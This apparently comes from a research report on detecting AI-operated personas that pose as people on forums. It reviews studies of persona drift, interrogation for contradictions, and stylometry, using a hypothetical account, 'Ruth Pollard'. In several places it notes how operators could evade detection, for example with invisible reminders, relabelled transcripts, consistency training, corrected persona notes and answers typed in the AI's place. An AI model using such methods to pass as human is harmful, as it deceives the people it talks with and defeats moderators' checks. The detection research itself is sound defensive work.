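### Drift in very long working sessions

The longest tests involve programming agents and concern the ordinary assistant character that developers train into a model. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions from users of two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points they copied the state of the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, leaving the original untouched. A model asked for its favourite programming language may say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but name Python after hours of debugging.

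The researchers scored answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner, and compared them with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. In one session of 9,643 steps, scores for 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points. Across the whole collection, the shift was already present at the earliest checkpoint and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software condenses older material to make room, had almost no effect, with an average change of 0.03 points across 169 compactions.

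These scores depend on the model used as the judge. The main judge's scores showed an average shift of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but when five judges scored the answers, their averages differed even in direction. The ranking of models was more consistent across judges, with every judge's scores showing more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models are not necessarily steadier. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 between them.

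### Fading attention to the description

One proposed cause is that the character description carries less and less weight as a conversation grows. When a model produces its next word, a mechanism called attention distributes weights over all the earlier text, and the weights add up to 1. If every word had the same weight, the description's share would be

share = length of description / length of all text so far.

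A description of 200 words would have 10 percent of the weight after 2,000 words and 1 percent after 20,000.

Li and colleagues measured the actual share of attention that went to the system prompt in a small version of Llama 2 and found a different pattern. The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They explain this geometrically, using a simplified model. The chatbot's own text keeps its internal states within a narrow region that the system prompt helps to define. Text from somebody else can widen that region, which allows outputs further from the prompt. If this is right, an agent that replies to many strangers should drift more than one that only publishes monologues.

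In these measurements, attention and obedience decline together, but this does not prove that one causes the other. The researchers found better evidence by raising the weight on the system prompt, which made the chatbot more stable for a given loss of performance than two other remedies did.

Fading attention probably doesn't fully explain the drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found more drift in requests than in interviews after controlling for text length. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed sarcastic for 100 turns, while its cold persona became warmer under the same scripts. Simple dilution would also make the shift in the programming sessions grow with their length, but it did not.

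### The pull of the default assistant

Another explanation is that training gives a model a strong default character, and the model returns to it when nothing keeps it in another role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models. They had each model answer the same set of questions in 275 roles, recorded its internal activity, and calculated the direction in that activity along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction ran from theatrical or fantastical roles, such as bard and ghost, to sober ones, such as evaluator and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the sober end.

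When the researchers then directly pushed the models' internal activity away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to identify as somebody else. This is causal evidence that the direction matters for playing a persona. In ordinary use, emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature also moved the models away from their default character, while programming and practical questions kept them in it.

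This could explain why fictional characters lasted longer in interviews than in conversations full of requests. If the same holds on forums, Ruth would begin to sound like an assistant sooner if she explained how to appeal a parking fine than if she reminisced about old bus routes. The link between the two sets of results is an inference, since the models and tests were different. The work on internal directions also shows that models can drift away from the assistant persona, so an investigator who looks only for increasing politeness and tidiness would miss some of the drift.

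The default also differs between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then removed the part due to the topic. The debates began in a shared region and ended in separate ones, each characteristic of a model. They call these end regions attractors, a physics term for states a system tends to return to.

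To check that the regions were separate, the researchers divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The ratios ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. That standard is too lenient, because two groups of endpoints with the same centre and spread would give a ratio of about 2, and only one model was far above that. The divergence between models persisted when no participant had a side to defend and when the researchers repeated the debates with different random seeds. Several accounts that run on one model might therefore drift towards the same manner, and detecting this would require comparing accounts.

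### Agreement with the conversation partner

Models also pick up the style of whoever they are talking to. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An AI-operated persona's style in a long thread may therefore partly reflect the people who reply to it. Two accounts with the same operator and model could diverge in style if they argue with different people.

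Some of this imitation seems to come from confusion about who wrote which message. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied echoing, in which one model gradually mirrors the other's language and views. They suspected that models lose track of authorship because the same message is "mine" for one participant and "yours" for the other. To prevent this, they stored a neutral transcript and relabeled it for each model before it replied, so that each model always saw its own messages labeled as its own.

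They compared the relabelled transcript with an ordinary one in conversations of up to 20 messages, using three models, 50 personas and three conversations per persona. At intervals they asked each persona about its worries, feelings and motives, and measured how far the answers had moved from its initial ones. Relabelling reduced this drift in all three models, with the largest reduction, 0.75 standard deviations, for feelings in GPT-4o-mini. Human checkers found no echoing left. Echoing may be a poor long-term signal of AI operation because operators could remove it this way without retraining a model. It was never strong evidence, since people also pick up phrases from each other.

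### Losing the description or the facts between sessions

An agent that runs for weeks has to restart repeatedly, and a fault in a restart can remove its persona abruptly. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes one such case, which began in February 2026 with Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of "heartbeats", scheduled moments when the software wakes the agent to check for tasks, the agent stopped answering as Paul, told its user that it could not send messages on Discord, and referred to Paul as somebody else.

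The software supplied the persona description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model then had the record of the conversation without the instruction to be Paul. Nothing went wrong in 46 tests with the description present on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation. These results counted against the suspicion that the repetitive heartbeats had crowded out the persona.

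Fraile Navarro then removed the description deliberately. After 1 to 15 heartbeats, 37 of 40 sessions showed some failure, compared with none of the 20 that kept the description. One heartbeat was as harmful as fifteen. But none of 20 sessions failed when a lively conversation with a person came just before the loss, so the conversation could sustain the persona for a while. Putting the description back restored Paul in every session where this was tried: ten with the full description, ten with a version that didn't mention Discord, and five in which the description disappeared and returned within one conversation.

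The failures were often hard to see from outside. When the user contradicted the confused agent, normal conversation resumed in 13 of 37 cases. However, when the experimenter asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered who they were, only one answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents that had kept their description answered as Paul. The user would also have missed some of the obvious failures, because the delivery software discarded replies that contained only a routine acknowledgement, including 9 of the 37 failed replies. The software now supplies the description on every turn by default.

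For a persona on a forum, this fault would cause a sudden break in identity or a period of unanswered messages rather than a slow change of style. The fault depends on an error in the software around the model, which operators can correct once they notice it.

Forgetting biographical facts is a separate problem, which depends on what the memory store saves and retrieves. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a related loss in a system that compresses a backstory of about 200 tokens (word fragments) into a fixed list of 384 numbers. The system tended to keep broad traits such as political orientation and lose secondary ones such as a person's particular economic pressures. A text-based memory store would not necessarily lose the same things.

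None of the experiments in this section measure how often an agent with a memory store misstates a fact from its own life several weeks later, which is the rate needed for the calculation with 420 facts. The compactions in the programming sessions are little help in estimating it, because the questions asked there were about the assistant's manner and preferences.

### Reminders

Simple reminders slow drift. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds in their 1,200 conversations, one sixth of which had no reminders. One kind was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, and another repeated the whole persona description. The software sent these either on a fixed schedule or when the observers' ratings had changed by more than a set amount. A more elaborate version used a separate model to compare recent behaviour with the persona's early behaviour and write a short correction for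 the next reply.

| Reminder | Score after turn 4 | Score after turn 28 | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

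Giving reminders only after signs of drift had no clear advantage over giving them on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered much more, although the experiment tested the specific corrections only in combination with drift detection. No method stopped the decline completely.

The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could begin to work. With specific corrections, the score fell by 7.7 points in total, but only 1.6 of those points were lost after turn 8, at a rate of about 0.3 points every four turns. Most of the drift therefore happened before the first correction. An operator who started correcting earlier might reduce it further, but the experiment did not test that.

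In the programming sessions, Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all models by inserting a single reminder, an exchange of about 78 tokens. A similar exchange that did not mention the persona restored compliance with formatting rules just as well, so part of the reminder's effect may have come from the interruption itself.

### Training for consistency

Training can change the model itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worked with simulated patients, students and chat partners. One failure they wanted to prevent was a depressed patient who turns cheerful after a single reply from the therapist. They defined three measures of consistency, each of which uses a second model as the judge:

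- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that agree with the character description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies that agree with everything the persona wrote earlier.
- Question-and-answer consistency compares answers to test questions about the persona, inferred from the conversation so far, with answers taken from the description.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many conversations and receives a reward for each reply, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. Here the reward was a consistency score. Training reduced inconsistency by over 55 percent. The researchers' main measure after training was how well replies agreed with the persona description.

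A comparable reduction in factual contradictions would make detection far harder. The invented persona that contradicts itself on 5 percent of checked facts would do so on only 2.25 percent, barely above the 2 percent assumed for people. The number of facts needed for the same confidence would rise from about 420 to about 44,000, which is sixty years of posts at two facts a day. This is only an illustration, because the experiment did not measure factual contradictions over months.

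Training on a real person's speech can also make a persona's voice more consistent. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained three models on transcripts of public meetings, including appeals court hearings and school board sessions, and had them simulate whole meetings. Classifiers trained on the real speakers accepted 51 to 61 percent of the trained models' utterances as the intended person's, compared with 26 to 38 percent when the models had only a written description and examples. The trained models' acceptance rate differed by 2 to 14 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a meeting.

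The models probably found it easier to stay in persona because they could see only the latest 1,024 tokens of discussion, roughly 750 words, so little other text competed with the persona description. An operator could also keep a persona's voice steady by limiting the visible text, but the model would then lose access to what the persona wrote an hour earlier unless a memory store supplied it. Protecting style this way may therefore increase the risk of biographical contradictions.

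### From one conversation to months of posts

Experimenters know which character they assigned, and an outside investigator does not. Of the three measures that Abdulhai and colleagues defined, only line-to-line consistency needs nothing beyond the persona's own messages. For a history of T replies it is

C = 1/(T − 1) × Σ min J(earlier reply, reply t),

where the sum runs over replies 2 to T. J is 1 if the judge finds two replies compatible and 0 if not, and the minimum runs over all earlier replies. A single conflict with any earlier message thus gives a reply a score of 0.

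This scoring rule is strict enough to cause problems in long histories. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 pairs of compatible posts as contradictory, and that these errors are independent. The 400th post is compared with 399 earlier ones, so it has a 33 percent chance of scoring 0 even if everything in it is true. An honest person's consistency score would fall steadily as they posted more. An investigator would have to compare accounts with similar numbers of posts, or check only statements about the same subject.

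The passage of time is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A conversation of 28 turns may take an afternoon, whereas Ruth posts from March to May. If her software starts each post from the original description, drift may never carry over from one week to the next. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran 3,473 one-off conversations, and the assigned persona accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in scores. Restarting with the same description produced nearly the same character. An account run this way might drift during a long thread and return to the original character at the start of the next. That pattern would be stronger evidence of AI operation than a gradual change over months, but none of these experiments tested for it in real accounts.

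It is also unclear whether drift continues throughout a conversation. In the ADHD experiment it was still under way at turn 28, while in the programming sessions it appeared early and then levelled off. If drift levels off early, posts from March and May would look much the same, and comparing them would not reveal the drift.

Most of these measurements also lack a human comparison. A likelihood ratio needs the probability of the same change in a person's writing, and people also relax, tire and run out of things to say. Even for the simulated officials, whose creators had hours of real speech to work with, the test comparing early with late resemblance has no matching figure for the real officials.

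Finally, many of the tested models are older than those in use at the end of 2026, and most of the experiments did nothing to correct their drift. An operator can correct it with reminders like those in the ADHD experiment, which were invisible to the conversation partner and absent from the saved transcript. A detector tuned to uncorrected models would be set for more drift than a carefully run persona shows.

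## Experiments that question a persona for contradictions

An investigator can question Ruth Pollard on the forum instead of waiting for her to mention details such as a grandson. They can ask which depot she started at, who trained her and which route she drove first, then ask again in June. If every answer counts as a checkable fact, 50 questions produce as many facts in an hour as 25 days of posts at the earlier rate of two a day. The investigator can also choose subjects that a one-page character description leaves out.

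### Facts that are not settled until somebody asks

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model told to think of a number settles on one before anyone guesses it, as a person would. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate copies of the conversation, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model picks one number each time, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions should add up to about 1. Seven models answered "no" to every number, so their rates added up to 0. One version of GPT-4o came close, with a sum of 1.09, but its sum was 2.18 when it had only three numbers to choose from.

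*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would keep to a secret choice throughout a longer game. One model received a list of ten numbers or ten things (a panda, for example) and had to pick one secretly. Another model asked yes-or-no questions to find it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had picked, so that the question wouldn't affect the real game. In nearly every game, the pick changed at least once. Depending on the model and the version of the game, it changed on 11 to 100 percent of turns.

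Many of these changes caused no contradiction in the conversation. GPT-4o's number changed on 43 percent of turns, yet a checking model found no contradiction in any of its number games. If the target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, an earlier "yes" to "Is it an animal?" is still correct. The change can be detected only when an earlier answer rules out the new target, which is a good reason to ask questions that build on each other.

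Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model with access only to the public conversation cannot reliably stay consistent with a secret. Suppose, for example, that all the text available to the model fits two depots equally well. The probabilities of its next words depend only on that text, which is the same whichever depot is supposed to be Ruth's, so they cannot favour the "true" one. A reasoning model may settle on a depot in its private working, but chat software normally discards that working before the next turn.

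Baldelli and colleagues tested this with Hangman, where the model must choose a secret word, and with a game in which it plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns they split each conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about that secret and about alternatives that still fitted. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. Four open models passed between 2 and 26 percent of the time. Adding one of four existing memory systems mostly didn't help, because those systems save what appears in the conversation, and the secret never had. When the model had to rewrite a private note on every turn, the pass rate rose to between 76 and 100 percent in Hangman, but ranged from 18 to 96 percent in the patient game.

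Ruth's depot differs from a Hangman word because the account eventually names it in public. After that, an ordinary memory store can usually supply the same answer in June. But the store has no answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, and a newly invented answer may not fit the earlier ones. An answer may also not be saved immediately. If two people ask about the depot in separate threads on the same afternoon, the threads are like two branches of the Hangman game, and the account could name a different depot in each.

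A model can also contradict itself even when it has the relevant facts in writing. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o had to secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed 13.5 percent of games without a contradiction. When the researchers showed it the object and the correct rankings throughout, that share rose only to 27.5 percent.

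### An automated interrogation

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, turned this kind of questioning into an automated test. The researchers, at the Korean university KAIST, took the idea from a 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who exposed false identities by asking linked follow-up questions, confronting suspects with outside facts and making them repeat their accounts. In PICON, language models do the interrogating:

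1. The questioner asks ten basic questions from an international survey, on subjects such as birth year, work and children.
2. It asks 40 follow-up questions, each based on earlier answers. If the persona says it teaches at a university, the questioner may ask for the code of last semester's course.
3. After each answer, another model picks out names that a web search can check, such as schools and employers, along with the claims made about them. The questioner searches for them and asks the persona to confirm that it has found the right one.
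4. The questioner repeats the ten basic questions.
5. An evaluator model reads the whole record and marks contradictions, refuted claims and changed answers.

The evaluator compares each answer with everything before it, so it can catch conflicts that appear only when three or more answers are considered together. One persona named its spouse, later said that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. In simpler failures, a supposedly retired school librarian turned out to be working at an elementary school, and a tour company's supposed website had no registered domain.

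PICON's internal consistency score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the share of answers that contradict nothing earlier (a) and the share of questions that receive a substantive answer (b). The score is low if either share is low, so a persona can't get a high score by dodging every question.

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups. One group came from the commercial service Character.ai. Two groups, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, used models that researchers had trained to play personas, and the other five ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash with written profiles. For comparison, 63 people answered the same kind of interview questions about their own lives.

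| Group | Answers that contradict earlier ones | Substantive answers | Checked claims refuted | Same answer when asked again | Same answer in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 86% | 5% | 94% | not reported |
| Character.ai | 25% | 81% | 21% | 46% | 55% |
| OpenCharacter | 46% | 11% | 30% | 14% | 59% |
| Consistent LLM | 4% | 20% | 0% | 14% | 31% |
| Human Simulacra | 12% | 74% | 11% | 83% | 87% |
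| Nemotron | 3% | 71% | 3% | 93% | 84% |
| Descriptive Persona | 3% | 60% | 2% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepPersona | 2% | 62% | 2% | 89% | 92% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 2% | 38% | 0% | 95% | 79% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no group matches people once all the measures are combined. That standard is sensible for deciding whether personas can stand in for human research participants, which is their purpose, but it is less useful for detection. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, and lost points mainly for evasive or irrelevant answers. Many real people on a forum would also refuse to answer questions about personal matters such as their marriage certificate.

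If 1 percent of accounts are AI-operated, as assumed earlier, an investigator needs 6.8 nats of evidence to be 90 percent confident that an account is one of them. If answers are independent, about 36 would provide that much evidence against a Character.ai persona, which contradicts itself on 25 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for people. A Nemotron persona contradicts itself on only 3 percent of answers, so the investigator would have to identify it by its unusual consistency, which would take about 700 answers, or 14 interviews.

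Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM to reduce contradictions. It rarely contradicted itself in PICON, but it gave a substantive answer to only one question in five and the same answer to only 14 percent of repeated questions. An automatic reward for consistency evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can hold a conversation about its persona's life.

The new-session test is the closest of these measurements to asking Ruth the same question in March and again in June. The researchers cleared the conversation and repeated the basic questions. For Nemotron, Descriptive Persona and Twin 2K 500, agreement was 9 to 16 percentage points lower than within a single session. A memory store would probably reduce that drop by keeping the earlier answers available.

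Staying on one subject is a harder test of a persona's written profile. In a small follow-up with one persona per group, the questioner spent the whole interview on a single subject, either employment, occupation or education. The average internal consistency score fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. The Character.ai and Human Simulacra personas kept answering but contradicted themselves more, apparently because they invented details their profiles didn't contain. Some others stopped giving useful answers, while personas with broad profiles did better.

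### Puzzles for the models of 2024

Gressel and colleagues designed the challenges mentioned earlier to expose a model within one reply. The explicit ones were small puzzles, such as counting letters or deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The implicit ones were messages meant to make the model drop its assigned role. Across nine leading models, explicit challenges exposed the model 78.4 percent of the time and implicit ones 22.9 percent.

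People failed 22 percent of the explicit puzzles, so failing one had a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.784/0.22, or 3.6, which is far too weak to support an accusation. Role-play also caused some of the models' failures. A model playing a car salesman often ignored the puzzle and kept selling, as a real salesman might. When the instructions included examples of such challenges and advice on staying in character, the combined exposure rate for the salesman fell from 43 to 21 percent.

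These percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The puzzles relied on the way models break words into tokens, and they required answers too short for models to show any working. Gressel and colleagues expected agents with access to tools to make the puzzles obsolete. Such an agent can count letters by running a short program, and reasoning models can work through a puzzle before they reply. A puzzle that people fail 22 percent of the time is probably now harder for people than for a well-equipped agent.

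The same study showed that too much ability can also be suspicious. The researchers caught some participants secretly using language models by their fluent replies in Hmong and Zulu. After they removed 20 such participants from a group of 41, an automated judge still classified 11 percent of the human replies to implicit challenges as AI, mostly minimal answers like "good" and "sure". Many participants were confused or annoyed at being treated like a bot.

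### What works on human liars

Psychologists have long studied how to question people who have prepared a false story. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, separately interviewed members of pairs about a restaurant lunch, which some pairs had shared and others had only agreed to claim. The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done there. The interviewer then asked unexpected questions about the order of events and where people sat, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout. Lying pairs agreed with each other less than truthful pairs did, but only on the unexpected questions. Using that agreement, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80 percent of liars and truth-tellers, and the drawings were particularly useful.

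Later results are mixed. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, an experiment in which liars hid a plan to install a computer virus, found no difference between liars and truth-tellers in how plausible or detailed their answers were. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (2018), trained interviewers questioned 120 students about an errand across a campus, which half of them had only pretended to run. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but they did help separate observers who read the transcripts, especially when the questions were about places and times. Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a reanalysis of earlier studies in which statistical comparisons of answers reached 78 percent accuracy and human judgements 62 percent. A forum keeps its transcript,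 so a moderator could compare answers systematically instead of relying on an impression formed during the exchange.

*The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* (Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori, 2017) describes the experiment closest to checking an online profile. Twenty Italian volunteers memorised a false identity card with their own photograph, and twenty others answered as themselves. Each answered 32 yes-or-no questions by clicking with a mouse. Some questions covered details on the card, such as the year of birth. Others covered facts that follow from those details, such as the person's age, their zodiac sign or the capital of their home region. The software recorded errors, timing and the path of the mouse, which tended to wander more when people lied.

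The best classifier correctly identified 38 of the 40 people, and the same methods got 18 to 20 right in a new group of 20 Germans. Errors distinguished liars from truth-tellers better than mouse movements did. On the memorised facts, liars and truth-tellers each made 2 errors in 240 answers. On the unexpected questions, truth-tellers made 5 errors in 240 answers and liars made 82, so an error on one of these questions had a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favour of a false identity.

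These questions worked because a person has to work out the zodiac sign of somebody born in January. A language model can do that at once, so the same question would miss many AI-operated personas. Questions for a model should cover details that the persona's description probably omits, or that someone can check against records. Mouse paths are also unavailable in ordinary forum posts. *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics* applied the unexpected-questions method to typed answers, with typing rhythm instead of mouse movement. A website could record that rhythm, but other users see only the finished message.

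Choosing fair questions is difficult. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* praises the accuracy of Monaro and colleagues' method but criticises the lack of clear guidelines for generating unexpected questions. A question about someone's star sign can be unfair, because a truthful person who has never cared about astrology may not know it.

### How often honest people contradict themselves

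The truth-tellers in the Italian experiment got 0.8 percent of the expected questions wrong and 2.1 percent of the unexpected ones, which is very close to the 2 percent assumed for people in the earlier calculations. In PICON, people contradicted an earlier statement on 6 percent of answers, or about three times in a 50-question interview. A person one standard deviation worse than average did so on about 11 percent.

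In one experiment, people clicked "yes" or "no" to questions about their own homes, which left little room for confusion, whereas the PICON participants typed free answers to increasingly specific questions for 40 to 60 minutes. Many of the PICON participants were Korean, and the interview was in English. Some of the contradictions may also be the evaluator's mistakes, since it agreed with human annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other. The 94 percent agreement on repeated questions also understates people's reliability, because the evaluator counted replies such as "I already answered that" as inconsistent.

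Every participant in these experiments gave all their answers within a single session, so the experiments didn't measure how consistent people are over months. A participant who guesses in March that they changed jobs in 2011 can still remember the guess an hour later, but may guess 2012 in June. A baseline for real forum accounts would have to include such errors, so 2 percent looks too low for dates of past events, though perhaps not for a year of birth.

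### Six questions for Ruth

Suppose that in June 2026 a moderator asks Ruth's account six linked questions. Its profile gives her age as 58 and describes nineteen years as a bus driver, and in a March post she mentioned having lived in Hull all her life. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer | Conflict | How an honest person might give this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year were you born? | 1967 | None | |
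| When did you leave school? | 1984, at sixteen | None, if her birthday is in the autumn | |
| Which school was it? | The name of a local school | Council records show that it opened in 1991 | Her old school merged or changed its name, and she used the new one |
| When did you start on the buses? | 2007 | None | |
| How old were you then? | 31 | Someone born in 1967 was 39 or 40 in 2007 | She was thinking of an earlier driving job |
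| Where were you living? | Leeds | The post from March | She meant that Hull has always been home |

The age of 31 is the most serious conflict. It appears only when the moderator combines the birth year with the starting year, and people are unlikely to be wrong by eight years about how old they were when they began a long career. A one-year error would mean very little. The school would be strong evidence if the records showed that no earlier school had used the name or the site. "All my life" is a loose phrase, so the answer about Leeds deserves little weight.

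If the moderator nevertheless treats all three conflicts as equal and independent, the result depends on which kind of persona the moderator suspects. With Character.ai's contradiction rate of 25 percent and the human rate of 6 percent, three conflicts and three clean answers multiply the odds of AI operation by about 37, which raises a starting probability of 1 percent to 27 percent. With Nemotron's rate of 3 percent, the same answers divide the odds by about seven, because such a persona would contradict itself three times in six answers even less often than a person would. The moderator would then have more reason to think that Ruth was a person.

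She could still be a person with an invented life. The liars in the Italian experiment got 34 percent of the unexpected questions wrong, so a human sockpuppeteer could easily produce these answers. It would be useful to ask about the age and the school again, in a neutral way. An honest driver can usually explain where the 31 came from, and the explanation gives the moderator something else to check. A model can also produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation adds facts that have to agree with the earlier ones.

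### Cost, privacy and the operator's reaction

A PICON interview cost between $0.54 and $1.59 per persona with commercial models and took between 14 minutes and about three hours. The greater burden is on the people who have to answer. At 50 minutes each, the 49,500 people wrongly flagged in the earlier example would spend about 41,000 hours being interviewed. Kim and colleagues paid their participants $30 each.

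The questions are intrusive too. A birth year, a school and a home town are common answers to account-security questions, so people have good reason not to give them to a stranger. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may have changed all three on purpose. The PICON study had ethics approval, informed consent and restricted storage for the answers. A forum member who questions a suspected persona is unlikely to offer any of these protections.

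Refusal to answer also weakens the test. PICON instructed both personas and people to answer sincerely, but the operator of a false persona has no reason to comply. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot find contradictions if a participant evades every question. Counting refusals as evidence would catch some personas, but it would also count against people who are protecting their privacy.

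Finally, an operator who reads a sudden run of questions about schools and start dates can tell what the investigator suspects, and can then answer in the AI's place or correct the persona's notes afterwards. The school question may therefore work only once. Casual questions spread over several weeks would attract less attention, but they would produce facts more slowly, and the moderator would be questioning real members under false pretences.

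## Writing style and conversational habits over an account's history

An investigator can study the writing style of Ruth's account using only the posts already on the forum, which avoids the risk of alerting whoever runs the account by questioning it.

### How stylometry works

The basic task in stylometry is authorship verification, or deciding whether two sets of texts have the same author. An investigator could compare Ruth's March posts with her May posts, or with posts from another account.

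The oldest methods count things that writers rarely think about. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" work well because people need them on every topic and use them at different rates. Punctuation habits and sentence length also differ between writers. To compare two sets of texts, the investigator lists these measurements for each and calculates how far apart the lists are. Two accounts that complain about potholes may look alike only because they share a subject, so some methods replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with the names of their word classes before comparing the texts.

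Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested six authorship verification methods, three of which don't use neural networks. Of these three, one measures how many nine-character strings two texts share. Another checks whether the disputed text is closer to the suspected author's writing than to similar texts by other people. The third, LambdaG, estimates how probable the text's grammar is for the suspected author and for people in general, and compares the two as a likelihood ratio.

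Newer methods use learned embeddings. LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts, converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts by the same person towards similar lists. For two lists a and b, the cosine distance is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, applied LUAR to Amazon reviews of about 700 words each, by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. The AUC was 0.96.

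Short texts make the task much harder. In *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), LUAR had an AUC of 0.76 when it compared single blog posts, which averaged 207 words, and 0.96 with five posts combined, or roughly 1,000 words. If Ruth writes 30 words at a time, an investigator would need about 35 posts from each period to match that length.

Even an AUC of 0.96 leaves many errors. In the Amazon test, the average distances for the two kinds of pairs were about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If both sets of distances follow bell curves with the same spread, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unchanged accounts would detect only about 55 percent of real changes in author.

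### What style can reveal about a persona

An investigator needs different comparisons to determine whether a model wrote an account's posts, whether the account's writer changed, and whether several accounts have the same writer.

A detector recognises a model's writing by comparing posts with what models and people usually write. In 2024, Gressel and colleagues expected methods based on how a text looks to fail eventually, but detection of longer texts has improved greatly since then. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked current models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of fully AI-written documents, as did the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written.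 One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. The documents averaged about 750 words, so the results are little evidence of how well detection works on a 30-word complaint about potholes.

As in the Toronto keyboard sale, a correct verdict of this kind shows who wrote the words, but not whether the person behind the account exists.

An abrupt change of style can reveal that an account has passed from one writer to another. Zeng and Nini describe a case that did not involve AI. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed how often she used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

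A model might take over an established account in the same way. A persona's style could also change overnight because its operator has switched to another company's model. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, and it was right for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In news articles, for instance, GPT models tended to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, while Claude models put spaces around dashes. A sudden change in style can still have an innocent cause.

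Some accounts have such a recognisable style that a model can name them from one comment. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69 percent of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. A moderator might notice a takeover when the model stops recognising the account, though the study did not test this. The same ability could expose the real name of an honest person who posts under a pseudonym and has published elsewhere.

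Comparing accounts can reveal that several supposed people share one style. Sawant had a model write in the styles of 50 bloggers and measured the similarity of the results with LUAR, where higher scores mean more similar writing.

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same real blogger | 0.756 |
| Two different real bloggers | 0.626 |
| Model imitating the same blogger | 0.932 |
| Model imitating two different bloggers | 0.858 |

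The model's versions of two different people resembled each other more than one real blogger's posts resembled each other. A test designed for human authors could therefore attribute thirty personas run on one model to a single writer. Thirty strangers who all use the same writing assistant could produce the same result, so a shared style is much stronger evidence of a shared model than of a shared operator.

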